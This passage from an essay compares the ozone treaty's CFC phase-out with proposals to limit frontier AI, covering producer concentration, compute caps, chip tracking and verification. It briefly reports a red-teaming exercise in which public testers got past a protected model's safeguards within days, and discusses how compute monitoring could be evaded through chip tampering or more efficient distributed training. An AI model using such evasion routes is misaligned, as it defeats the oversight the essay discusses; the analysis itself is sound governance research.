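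The electronics industry is the more surprising case, because it cleaned circuit boards with CFC-113, which looked like the hardest CFC to replace. In early 1988 chemical companies said a substitute for it would be much harder to find than one for CFC-11 or CFC-12. The American military, the world's largest buyer of electronics, also required suppliers to clean with CFC solvents.

The same year, the telephone company AT&T and the firm Petroferm announced a cleaner made from natural materials. Other manufacturers switched to water-based cleaning, or changed the assembly process so that the boards needed no cleaning. World consumption of CFC-113 fell 54%, from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 tonnes in 1992. By 1991, some factories had already cut their use by 95%.

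Falkner gives three reasons why electronics companies moved so quickly. The solvent was a tiny part of the product's value and didn't end up in the product. The companies didn't depend on chemical suppliers for their success. And they were used to changing their processes as technology advanced. They also had reason to fear bad publicity, because in 1987 an American environmental group had used EPA data to name AT&T, IBM and four others as the country's largest CFC emitters. The military eventually dropped its requirement for CFCs.

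An environmental manager at one large electronics firm told Maxwell and Briscoe that his company thought it would be "better off moving at our own pace" than waiting for DuPont. But he also said that the change was bound to come sooner or later. Electronics firms were reacting to a treaty that was going to restrict their CFC supply, so someone who thinks the treaty needed few producers can fairly reply that with many producers, there would have been no treaty to react to.

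But these firms acted because they believed in the deadline. Having few producers may have made it more believable, particularly once DuPont announced it would stop making CFCs. A national law or a steep tax could have had much the same effect. By the mid-1990s the American tax on ozone-depleting chemicals had roughly tripled the price of many of them, and DeSombre notes that some observers credit the tax more than the limits. But she doubts that Congress would have passed the tax without the treaty.

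The electronics case is also weaker evidence about scattered users than the number of electronics factories might suggest, because AT&T, IBM and Nortel were very large companies with their own laboratories. A workshop with six employees couldn't have invented a new way to clean circuit boards, though it could have copied one.

### The users who waited

While other industries were cutting back, the use of ozone-depleting chemicals in refrigeration and air conditioning rose from about 420,000 tonnes in 1985 to over 480,000 in 1990. Equipment manufacturers had worked closely with CFC producers for years, and they waited for the producers to supply a replacement. They adopted HCFC-22 first, then HFC-134a.

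American car makers were so slow to switch that they did not plan to introduce air conditioners that used HFC-134a until 1994, the year DuPont intended to stop making CFCs. They pointed out that 140 million cars on the road would still need CFCs for repairs. The US government, which had been urging a faster phase-out, had to ask DuPont to keep making CFCs for another year.

In refrigeration, a few rich producers developed CFC substitutes that the users hadn't developed themselves. But hydrocarbons offered an alternative for part of the market. In 1992 Greenpeace persuaded DKK Scharfenstein, a nearly bankrupt East German manufacturer, to build ten refrigerators that used them. The big German manufacturers opposed the idea until customers started to want it. By 1996 hydrocarbons had 90% of the German household market, which hurt the chemical company Hoechst because it had been expanding its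 HFC production. American safety rules kept these refrigerators out of the United States, and large commercial cooling systems everywhere continued to rely on HCFCs and HFCs.

Andersen and colleagues estimate that by 2017 only 15% of the applications that once used ozone-depleting chemicals had switched to HFCs. In the other 85%, users had switched to a different kind of technology, contained the chemical better or done without it. The estimate counts applications rather than tonnes, and it describes the position thirty years after the treaty. But it suggests that the producers' own substitutes were indispensable for only a fairly small set of uses. Large-scale cooling in the 1990s was one of them, and a phase-out that excluded it would have missed one of the biggest uses.

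### Are HCFC and HFC producers really scattered?

The treaty's later history partly tests whether governments can agree on limits once production has spread. In 2007 the parties agreed to phase out HCFCs sooner, moving the deadline for developing countries from 2040 to 2030. In 2016, at Kigali in Rwanda, they agreed to cut HFCs, which hardly affect ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. Andersen and colleagues credit papers by the Dutch scientist Guus Velders and his colleagues, published in 2007 and 2009, with prompting the two decisions. By then China had become the largest producer of both groups of chemicals.

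| Chemicals and countries | Limit in 2026, as a share of the baseline | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| HCFCs, industrial countries | 0.5%, for servicing old equipment | End in 2030 |
| HCFCs, developing countries | 32.5% | 2.5% on average from 2030, for servicing |
| HFCs, most industrial countries | 60% | 30% in 2029 |
| HFCs, China and most developing countries | 100% | 90% in 2029 |
| HFCs, India and some other hot countries | No limit yet | 100% in 2028 |

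The HFC limits count each chemical by its effect on the climate relative to carbon dioxide. A tonne of HFC-134a counts as 1,430 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and a tonne of HFC-32 counts as 675. A limit of 1.43 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent therefore allows 1,000 tonnes of HFC-134a or about 2,120 tonnes of HFC-32.

China's environment ministry divides its national HFC limit among companies, chemical by chemical, much as EPA did with CFCs. For 2024 it allowed about 1.85 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, and producers could sell a little under half of that within China. India's baseline depends partly on its HFC use from 2024 to 2026, so for now Indian companies have some incentive to make and sell more. HCFC-22 is also a raw material for plastics such as Teflon, and the treaty doesn't limit that use, so some plants will keep running after 2030 and inspectors have to watch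 them.

HCFCs and HFCs have more producers than CFCs did, but not an enormous number. A rough count of HCFC-22 plants comes from a United Nations carbon-credit scheme, under which 19 plants in China, India, South Korea, Argentina and Mexico registered projects to destroy HFC-23, a by-product that is a very strong greenhouse gas. The true number was higher because newer plants weren't eligible. Five companies made HCFC-22 in India. Dozens of companies hold Chinese quotas for HCFCs or HFCs, with a few large ones, led by Juhua, holding much of the total. Outside the developing countries, production remained with a small group of multinationals, including the successors of DuPont and Atochem.

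These industries are less concentrated by company than the CFC industry was in 1986, but they may well be more concentrated by country, because a single government now regulates such a large part of the output. They are decent evidence that a treaty can cope with dozens of producers, some of them in countries that were once reluctant to join, but they provide very little evidence about whether one could cope with hundreds of producers in dozens of countries. It is also too early to call the HFC limits a success, since China doesn't have to make its first cut until 2029.

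The older, more concentrated HCFC producers weren't especially easy to deal with either. In the early 1990s, DuPont and Elf Atochem lobbied to keep HCFCs on the market for as long as possible. At Copenhagen in 1992, American negotiators won permission to use them in air conditioning for large buildings until 2030.

### Two hundred producers in sixty countries

Suppose that 200 companies of equal size, spread over 60 countries, had made a million tonnes of CFCs in 1987. Each would have made 5,000 tonnes, and the Herfindahl-Hirschman index would have been 50, compared with 1,100 or more for the real industry. Suppose also that the buyers were in the same places as in reality, with industrial countries using 80% of the total.

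Policing 200 companies in 60 countries might be easier than it sounds, because each government would oversee only three or four on average, fewer than the five that EPA dealt with. But the system would rely on 60 governments instead of about 20, and some of them would be weak, corrupt or uninterested.

Limits on consumption would still work, and would matter more, because having few buying countries can partly make up for having many producing countries. If industrial countries stopped using CFCs, the 200 companies would lose 800,000 tonnes of sales, whether or not they or their governments had agreed to anything. The price would fall, and other countries would buy more. But even if they bought a quarter more than before, world use would drop from 1 million tonnes to 250,000.

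That reduction wouldn't last on its own. If use in the remaining countries grew by 7% a year, it would double in about ten years. DeSombre cites a forecast from the time that India and China alone would account for a third of the world's consumption by 2008. The treaty would therefore still need developing countries to join, but the ban on trade with non-members would be less effective at persuading them. DeSombre explains that the ban could cut off a country's supply only if the developing countries able to make CFCs were inside the treaty, because otherwise they could form their own trading bloc. In the real negotiations, Mexico was the only one of these countries to sign at the start, and China and India held back until the treaty offered them money.

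If production had been spread evenly over 60 countries, 12 that stayed out of the treaty would have made 200,000 tonnes of CFCs a year, as much as all the developing countries were using. A country that wanted CFCs could have ignored the treaty and bought from those 12.

The treaty also provided for bans on importing products that contain CFCs, such as refrigerators, from non-members. Having many CFC producers would have weakened this part of the trade rules less, because it depends on where the customers are. Andersen and colleagues point out that factories that belonged to multinational companies or exported to industrial countries accounted for a significant part of CFC use in developing countries. A factory in Thailand that sold refrigerators to Europe would have had to give up CFCs no matter how many companies were willing to supply them.

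Import licences would cost about the same to run, since the work depends on the number of importers and ports. They would probably catch less smuggling, because smugglers could buy from up to 200 suppliers.

Paying producers to close would be expensive mostly because of the tonnage. Suppose donors paid for 120 companies in developing countries that made 600,000 tonnes between them. Closing them would cost $540 million at the price per kilogram that Russia's producers received, or $1.62 billion at China's price. If inspecting each plant cost $50,000 a year for five years, inspections would add $30 million, less than 2% of the higher figure. Inspecting ten large plants instead would save $27.5 million, a useful amount but not enough to determine whether donors could afford the scheme.

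Newcomers would be a worse problem than inspections. Once people know that donors pay for closures, it can be profitable to build a plant just to close it. This problem arose in the real programme, which had far fewer producers. In 1996 China applied for money to convert one halon plant while it was building others, which the rules allowed. The Fund's governing committee stopped this and ruled that plants built after August 1995 could get no money for conversion or closure. A cut-off date can work for any number of companies, but somebody has to know which plants existed on that date, and few governments would have had a reliable list of 200.

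The development of substitutes would probably have suffered most. At $1.50 a kilogram, a company making 5,000 tonnes a year would have sales of $7.5 million, less than a sixth of what DuPont spent on CFC alternatives in 1989. None of the 200 companies could have matched that research or expected a large share of the market afterwards. A large chemical company that made no CFCs might have done the research instead, with no old business to protect. Governments could also have paid for it, though Falkner says they never seriously considered doing so. Weaker research would hardly have affected spray cans and circuit boards, but substitutes for car air conditioning and commercial refrigeration might have arrived years later.

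On the other hand, 200 small companies would have been weaker lobbyists, so some limits might have come sooner. It is hard to say whether an earlier start would have made up for slower progress on refrigerants.

On these assumptions, a treaty would have been possible, but it would have had less leverage over countries that stayed out, there would have been more smuggling, and CFC refrigerants would have been phased out later. This conclusion depends most on the assumption that industrial countries used most of the CFCs. If consumption had been as scattered as production, no small group of governments could have shrunk the market, and the argument that the treaty needed concentration of some kind would look much stronger.

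### How scholars weigh the causes

Maxwell and Briscoe come closest to calling the industry's structure necessary, because they link economic incentives, one of their three necessary causes, to a concentrated and politically powerful industry. But they call the incentives necessary, not the concentration, and an industry can have a reason to accept controls without being concentrated. Spray-can makers had such a reason because they could switch to cheap hydrocarbons. The two also emphasize that some producers stood to gain more than others, which a count of companies doesn't show. This let environmental groups find an ally inside the industry. Maxwell and Briscoe add that resistance was weaker because the costs of switching were spread thinly across a great many users.

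DeSombre lists several pieces of luck that made ozone depletion easier to address than other environmental problems. The scientific uncertainty was fairly easy to resolve. The chemicals were man-made and had a limited range of uses. The countries most worried about the damage were also causing most of it, and the main producers of the chemicals were also the main inventors of the substitutes. Her list doesn't include the number of producers. Most of these advantages would have existed with 200 companies too, but inventing the substitutes required producers large enough to do the research.

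Epstein and colleagues argue that, in theory, the CFC makers should have been able to defeat a treaty, and the states, which were numerous and divided, should have failed to agree on one. Because the states did agree on a treaty, they infer that the characteristics of the participants were at best part of the explanation. Yet they also write that the concentration of production in a few companies and countries made the problem "more manageable". These judgements can both be right if concentration hindered agreement until the leading producers began to support a treaty, and helped afterwards. The changes they record after 1989 include those in scientific consensus, the availability of substitutes, dependence on CFCs and the way countries shared the costs.

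Whether a phase-out needs concentrated production may depend on other conditions. Suppose it requires a workable substitute, and also either few producers or few large buying countries. Then it needs few producers only when buyers are spread across many countries. In 1987 most buyers lived in a few rich countries, so on this assumption the ozone treaty did not need the number of producers to be small.

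*Governing large-scale social-ecological systems* (Fleischman, Ban and colleagues, 2014) compares the ozone treaty with four other cases: pollution in the Rhine, fishing on the Great Barrier Reef, logging in Indonesia and the Atlantic bluefin tuna fishery. All five involve many more participants than the villages and small fisheries where most of the theory comes from. Ozone, the Rhine and the reef improved anyway. They had good environmental monitoring and rules that suited the problem and made clear who could do what. The forests and the tuna had weak monitoring and continued to decline. On this evidence, group size matters less than Olson's theory would suggest.

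The Rhine offers some support for the other side. Governments reached agreements with large industrial firms, which reported their own discharges and faced penalties, and pollution from factory pipes fell. Farmers were far more numerous and nobody monitored them, and runoff from their fields proved harder to reduce. This is probably the closest the study comes to comparing few polluters with many under the same governments. The comparison is imperfect because runoff from a field is also harder to sample than discharge from a pipe. Two hundred CFC producers would still have been factories that inspectors could monitor more easily than farms.

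Fleischman and colleagues present their comparison as a source of hypotheses rather than a test, and five cases are too few for much more. They also warn that the results for group size may depend on how each case defines its groups. The ozone case supports this warning. Fleischman and colleagues describe its participants as having fairly similar interests, but the study they draw on, by Epstein and colleagues, rates the states' interests as highly varied. One could equally well define the participants as about twenty companies, the 24 countries that signed in 1987, or everyone who owned a refrigerator.

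## What does the CFC case suggest about the few companies that build frontier AI?

Deciding whom to count is also difficult with frontier AI, the models at or near the highest current capability. Between five and ten companies can train these models. About three factories make the main component of the chips those companies use. Once a developer publishes a model, anyone with suitable hardware can run it. People who think governments could limit AI development sometimes cite the ozone treaty, but few say which of these numbers they mean, and most don't mention numbers.

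### Who compares AI with the ozone treaty

The ozone treaty is a minor precedent in this debate. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists institutions that scholars have used as models for international AI bodies, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, the physics laboratory CERN and various arms control agreements. The ozone treaty isn't among its examples. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which sets out ways for governments to pause frontier training, discusses the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons, an arrangement on exports of military technology, and the American programme to develop Covid-19 vaccines. It also proposes a licensed production quota for AI chips, which is close to what EPA did with CFCs, but the models it gives for the quota are American limits on controlled drugs and the output agreements of OPEC, the oil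 exporters' group.

Writers who cite the ozone treaty mostly leave the producers out. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) attribute its success to clear scientific consensus, identifiable alternatives to the chemicals, and economic arrangements that made joining attractive to developing countries. They discuss ozone under climate governance and think AI will be harder to govern, partly because it involves "more diverse actors". That is doubtful if the actors are the developers of frontier models, since nearly everyone emits greenhouse gases, but it makes more sense if they include everyone who builds or uses AI.

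Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, focuses on how research under the Vienna Convention came before binding limits. Finke would reverse this order for AI, because AI improves much faster than the ozone layer was thinning. Governments would first cap the computing power that developers may use to train a model, then spend up to five years agreeing when to relax the cap. This comparison does not involve the number of producers. The number is also absent from the description of a Center for Humane Technology podcast episode on the treaty's lessons for AI, which emphasises scientists, diplomats and heads of industry working together.

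In his 2025 talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) cites the ozone treaty to show that limits on AI would have some precedent. But he warns that the CFC market was worth about $10 billion, while shares in Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, were worth $4 trillion. The second figure is 400 times the first, but annual sales and the value of a company's shares aren't comparable, and Scher estimates the gap between the industries at about 30 times, or one and a half orders of magnitude. That may be too low, because DuPont's Joseph Glas put world CFC sales at only $3 billion.

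Commenters did discuss the number of producers in reply to a short post by Tom Dlal marking the treaty's anniversary on the Effective Altruism Forum in September 2024. One reader objected that the treaty's success was a poor guide to AI because ozone was an exceptionally easy problem, with a concentrated industry, very few plants and easy substitution. Someone replied that AI is also concentrated, with a handful of leading laboratories in one country, and that pausing them for a while wouldn't be very hard.

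The leading CFC producers resisted limits for more than a decade, and refrigeration users waited years for a replacement. Having few producers did not make the CFC problem easy, contrary to the assumption in both comments. Evidence that AI has equally few producers would therefore not show that an agreement is close.

### Five to ten developers

Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, thinks governments can concentrate on five to ten of the world's largest companies. In the summer of 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, graded seven companies in a safety index, which Grey and Segerie reproduce. Five of them (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta) are American or American-owned, and the other two (Zhipu AI and DeepSeek) are Chinese.

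Ten companies with equal market shares would score 1,000 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, and five would score 2,000. Unequal shares would raise either score. The shares assumed earlier for the world's CFC makers gave a score of 1,100 to 1,290, so by a simple count of companies, frontier AI is about as concentrated as CFC production was, or somewhat more so.

Chip production is even more concentrated. Nvidia designs many of the chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures many of their key components, and the Dutch company ASML makes essential machines for TSMC. Scher estimates that about three factories make all the logic dies, the parts that do the calculating, though he calls the figure speculative. Belfield notes that many steps in the supply chain have only one to three companies, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each type of equipment on the international control list for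 nuclear exports.

| Stage | CFCs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Main input | Carbon tetrachloride, from about sixteen plants in China alone by 2019 | Chips, with logic dies from about three factories |
| Product | About twenty companies, five or six of them large | Five to ten companies |
| Use | Many thousands of businesses | Anyone with suitable hardware, once a developer publishes a model |

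A company that doesn't train frontier models today may still be able to. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) cites a 2023 estimate by the researcher Lennart Heim that fewer than 100 actors, and probably about 30, could gather enough chips to train a state-of-the-art model. Rising costs have probably excluded some of them since. But the gap between those 30 and the seven companies that do train frontier models resembles the gap between the countries that could have made CFCs in 1987 and those that did.

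Finke cites an estimate that Chinese models have lagged the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023, which qualifies the claim that all the leading laboratories are in one country. A treaty that covered only American companies would therefore leave out producers less than a year behind them. DuPont had a similar concern about CFC controls that applied only to American producers.

### A common rule, but no substitute to sell

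Some AI companies resemble DuPont in wanting a rule that also applies to their rivals. Finke describes the developers as competitors that each want, or claim to want, to slow down but fear that others would overtake them. At the World Economic Forum in 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind said they favoured a slower pace but worried about whether an international agreement was feasible.

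In September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation. Later that month it joined Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI in signing a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord isn't legally enforceable, so it doesn't give a company the assurance DuPont wanted that its rivals would be bound too. A national law would give that assurance about American rivals but not Chinese ones.

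A limit on training could save the companies a lot of money. Suppose five developers each earn $25 billion a year from their existing models, before training costs, and spend $20 billion a year training new ones.

| Situation | Yearly profit per company |
|---|---|
| All keep training | $5 billion |
| All stop | $25 billion |
| One trains and takes half of each rival's business | $55 billion (others $12.5 billion) |
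| All stop, and free models cut earnings by four-fifths | $5 billion |

As with the cap on chemical output, all five AI companies gain if everyone stops, but each gains more if it continues while the others stop. They would therefore have good reason to ask for a government-enforced limit.

The last row shows why that gain might be temporary. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download and run the model. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in May 2026 that these open-weight models lagged the best models by about four months. Under a cap on training, the leaders would stop improving their models through training while developers of open-weight models caught up. If that took four months, each leader in the example would make about $11.7 billion in the first year. After that, each would make $5 billion a year, no more than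 while they were racing.

DuPont expected to replace its CFCs with chemicals that few other companies could make. An AI company under a training cap would be selling something that others might soon give away. That could reduce its earnings, though customers also pay for reliability, support and a familiar product, which could limit the fall. DuPont was also giving up a product that barely covered its costs, whereas investors value AI companies largely for models the companies haven't built yet.

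Safer AI is the closest equivalent to a CFC substitute. If governments required strong evidence of safety, a company that could supply it would gain customers from those that couldn't, much as makers of CFC replacements did. Hausenloy and colleagues, who propose a single international laboratory for advanced AI, expect safer designs to come with a "safety tax", meaning they would perform worse or take longer to build. Without a rule, customers would tend to prefer the less safe product, just as refrigerator makers preferred CFCs at $1.50 a kilogram.

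Hausenloy and colleagues concede that there is little evidence so far that safer designs work. In the index that Grey and Segerie reproduce, none of the seven companies scored above a D for planning against existential risks. Even a narrower kind of safety is hard to certify, as an experiment described by Finke shows. Testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model produce harmful answers to ten test questions, and none succeeded on all ten. When the developers opened a similar challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days.

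No AI company has a safer alternative to its current systems that is as far along as the CFC substitutes DuPont had found by the late 1970s. A deadline might help, since electronics firms found ways to replace CFC-113, which they used to clean circuit boards, only after governments had agreed to restrict it. But those firms could tell whether a board was clean, while AI companies have no comparably clear test of whether a system is safe.

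### Would the rules protect incumbents?

Companies that ask for regulation may be hoping to keep competitors out. A quota on AI chips could also bring chipmakers the kind of windfall that EPA expected CFC producers to get from their allowances. If governments gave the quotas to existing manufacturers and demand kept rising, the shortage would raise prices. OPEC's members limit output partly to raise prices, so OPEC is an awkward model for a safety policy. A ban on publishing weights would protect AI developers' earnings more directly, by removing the free models in the last row of the table.

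Belfield would let companies accumulate large numbers of advanced chips only if they accepted government oversight. A new developer would then need permission before it could compete. Belfield replies that the rules would cover only training runs above a high threshold, such as 10²⁶ calculations, and that complying would add a small fraction to the cost of a run. No start-up or university could afford such a run anyway. On these assumptions, the rules would exclude almost no developers that could otherwise afford the training.

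That answer becomes weaker if governments have to lower the threshold. Compliance costs of $20 million will barely affect a developer that spends $10 billion on a model, but they will add 50% to the cost of a $40 million model.

The CFC case also suggests that a rule can be good even if incumbents profit from it. DuPont hoped to gain from the phase-out, which still worked. It is more useful to ask how far incumbents' support extends. AI companies may support licences and audits but oppose anything that ends their main business, just as a CFC maker without a substitute had reason to accept a cap but not a ban.

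The agreement described in MIRI's *Summary* (2026) would forbid member states from developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) or letting anyone in their territory work towards it. Its supporters can't assume that a company calling for national regulation is close to supporting such a ban.

### Monitoring chips instead of chemicals

Large data centres are at least as easy to find as chemical plants. Scher points out that one H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, draws about as much power as an average home, so a data centre with 50,000 of them uses as much as a sizeable town. Companies usually announce such projects because local governments like the jobs. Belfield expects that by 2030 a single training run could need five gigawatts of power and the equivalent of tens of millions of H100s.

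Inspectors could also start earlier in the supply chain, at the chip factories. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes giving each advanced chip an identifier when it is made and recording every later owner, location and declared use. Factories would log each batch of silicon wafers, and inspectors would compare the logs with shipping papers and sales records. This is much like comparing a CFC plant's output with the carbon tetrachloride it bought. Scher thinks governments should be able to track every new chip, since they would have only about three factories to watch at the start of the chain.

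The comparison with CFCs works less well once the chips leave the factory. CFC production was a good guide to the damage, but the same chip can be used for years, either to train new models or to answer questions with old ones. In this respect AI chips are more like carbon tetrachloride, and officials would have to check what each buyer does with the chips.

One of the three ways Scher describes to check what chips are used for is to have them report their own workloads, but a government that owns the chips may have the skill to tamper with them. Another is for inspectors to limit how fast groups of chips exchange data. This would hinder training across many groups, which requires them to share updates constantly, much more than answering questions, which requires sending only a little text.

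As a rough example, suppose each update to a trillion-parameter model takes two bytes per parameter, or 2 terabytes. Over a one-gigabit-per-second link, a single exchange takes about four and a half hours, and 10,000 exchanges take five years. But if engineers found a way to train the model with only 100 exchanges, those exchanges would take less than three weeks over the same link. Scher accepts that better methods of distributed training could make this kind of limit ineffective.

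In a third method, inspectors repeat a sample of the work that a data centre claims to have done. If the owner has lied about 5% of this work, an inspector who repeats 50 randomly chosen pieces has a 92% chance of finding at least one false claim. The method only covers chips that the inspector knows about. Scher calls the research on all three methods early-stage.

Small sites are a harder problem. MIRI's draft treaty sets its reporting threshold at the equivalent of eight H100s, which cost about $200,000 to $300,000. Scher hopes that most owners at that level will be companies that obey the law, and that employees will expose some of those that don't. The illegal use of CFC-11 is a reason for caution. According to *The atmosphere is not following protocol*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, investigators were astonished at how openly Chinese companies admitted it. Yet the rest of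 the world learned of it only through air samples.

AI governance has no equivalent of those air samples, because training a model in secret releases nothing that other countries can measure in the atmosphere. Electricity use and satellite images can point to a large undeclared site, but probably not to a small one.

Chips are also far easier to smuggle than CFCs. Ten tonnes of illegal CFCs sold for perhaps $100,000 in the 1990s, and three or four H100s are worth about that much at Scher's prices. Factories make millions of AI chips a year, and an inspector at a port has to find the few that have been diverted.

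Having few AI companies would help the US government monitor American developers and the Chinese government monitor Chinese ones. But as with Soviet CFCs, it would do little to help either government check on the other. For that, Scher's draft relies on international inspectors, intelligence agencies and a right to demand inspection of a suspicious site.

AI also improves through better training methods, so the draft would restrict some kinds of AI research. Scher admits that this ban looks hard to verify and calls that one of the plan's weak points. The ozone treaty didn't have to restrict research, because new ideas about making CFCs didn't damage the ozone layer until somebody built a plant.

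### When the product can be copied

Controlling CFC producers worked partly because refrigerators leaked and workshops that ran out of CFCs had to buy more. A copied AI model, however, isn't used up when someone runs it. At two bytes per parameter, the trillion-parameter model in the earlier example would fit on a portable drive, and anyone with the drive and enough chips could run it without the developer's help.

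Thieves can copy an AI model's weights. Belfield wrote in September 2024 that no AI company had reached the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, the level at which it could probably stop criminal gangs or disloyal employees. A developer can also publish its weights. A government can then punish the developer or forbid its next release, but it can't recall the copies people have already downloaded. By contrast, when China shut its illegal CFC-11 plants, emissions fell within about two years.

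Falling costs would have a slower effect. If training a model with some dangerous ability cost $1 billion today, and better methods and cheaper chips halved that cost every year, it would fall to $125 million after three years and about $31 million after five. Belfield expects costs at the frontier to rise instead, with each new generation costing billions and then tens of billions of dollars.

Both trends could continue together, with few companies at the frontier and many more able to reach a level that the frontier had passed a few years earlier. Whether the small number of frontier developers helps enforcement depends on which models are dangerous. If only the most advanced current model is dangerous, governments can keep watching a few companies. If models become dangerous at a fixed level of ability, the number of possible violators grows every year.

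Hausenloy and colleagues would lower the limit on computing power as training becomes more efficient. In 2023 they suggested starting at 10²⁴ calculations, a hundredth of the threshold Belfield discusses. Each reduction would bring more developers under the rule. They acknowledge that a threshold based on computing power may eventually become unworkable.

The harm one violator can do also matters. Ozone loss depends on the total amount of chlorine in the stratosphere, so a little cheating does limited harm. The yearly rise in CFC-11 emissions after 2012 was less than 2% of the peak yearly output of CFC-11 and CFC-12. MIRI's researchers believe that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone. If they are right, a treaty that 95% of developers obey could fail completely.

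Having few actors would then matter much more than it did for CFCs. If each actor able to build a dangerous system has the same 2% chance of failing to comply as each company in the Russian example, the chance that all of them comply is 87% for seven actors, 55% for 30, and 13% for 100. The estimate of seven comes from counting current developers, while 30 and 100 come from Heim's count of those who could assemble the chips.

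MIRI's proposed penalties reflect this concern. The ozone treaty went no further than restricting trade, but MIRI's agreement would include sanctions and restrictions on assets. If other methods fail, it would also recognise a right to carry out narrow cyber or military operations against facilities that are building superintelligence.

Newcomers could also arrive quickly. Finke reports that the fastest completion of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and so recommends that a country give four months' notice before leaving an AI agreement. Finke wants leading states to have time to respond if an outsider obtains enough chips to compete with them. The ozone treaty lets no country withdraw in its first four years, and its American and European negotiators could assume that a new competitor in CFCs would take years to emerge.

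### How long will the number stay small?

A call for a global moratorium on superintelligence, published in the online magazine Persuasion, refers to "a handful of companies" and a narrow, closing window for action. The window might close because, as Hausenloy and colleagues point out, AI is attracting heavy investment while chips become cheaper and more powerful. If an agreement is easier to reach with few developers, governments should make one before other developers catch up.

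Belfield sees less need to hurry because, if each generation keeps requiring far more computing power, the cost will limit the frontier to a few giant companies and their partners until at least 2030. Belfield also says the plan would lose much of its appeal if larger training runs stopped producing better results, or if developers learned to spread training across many sites.

Others would say the number of companies matters less than whether governments agree about the danger. Finke argues that countries accepted intrusive nuclear inspections because they believed nuclear war was an unacceptable risk, and expects them to accept similar limits on AI only if they come to see its risks in a similar way. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* notes that no event like the bombing of Hiroshima has led to such a view of AI. Scher also lists the lack of a shared belief that AI is dangerous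 as one difference from earlier treaties.

Having few CFC producers made parts of the ozone treaty easier to write and carry out, but governments didn't act until the ozone hole and the prospect of substitutes had changed what people wanted. Governments could wait because the number of producers barely changed in the thirteen years between the first warning and the treaty. An AI treaty that took as long would have to suit whatever industry exists in 2039.
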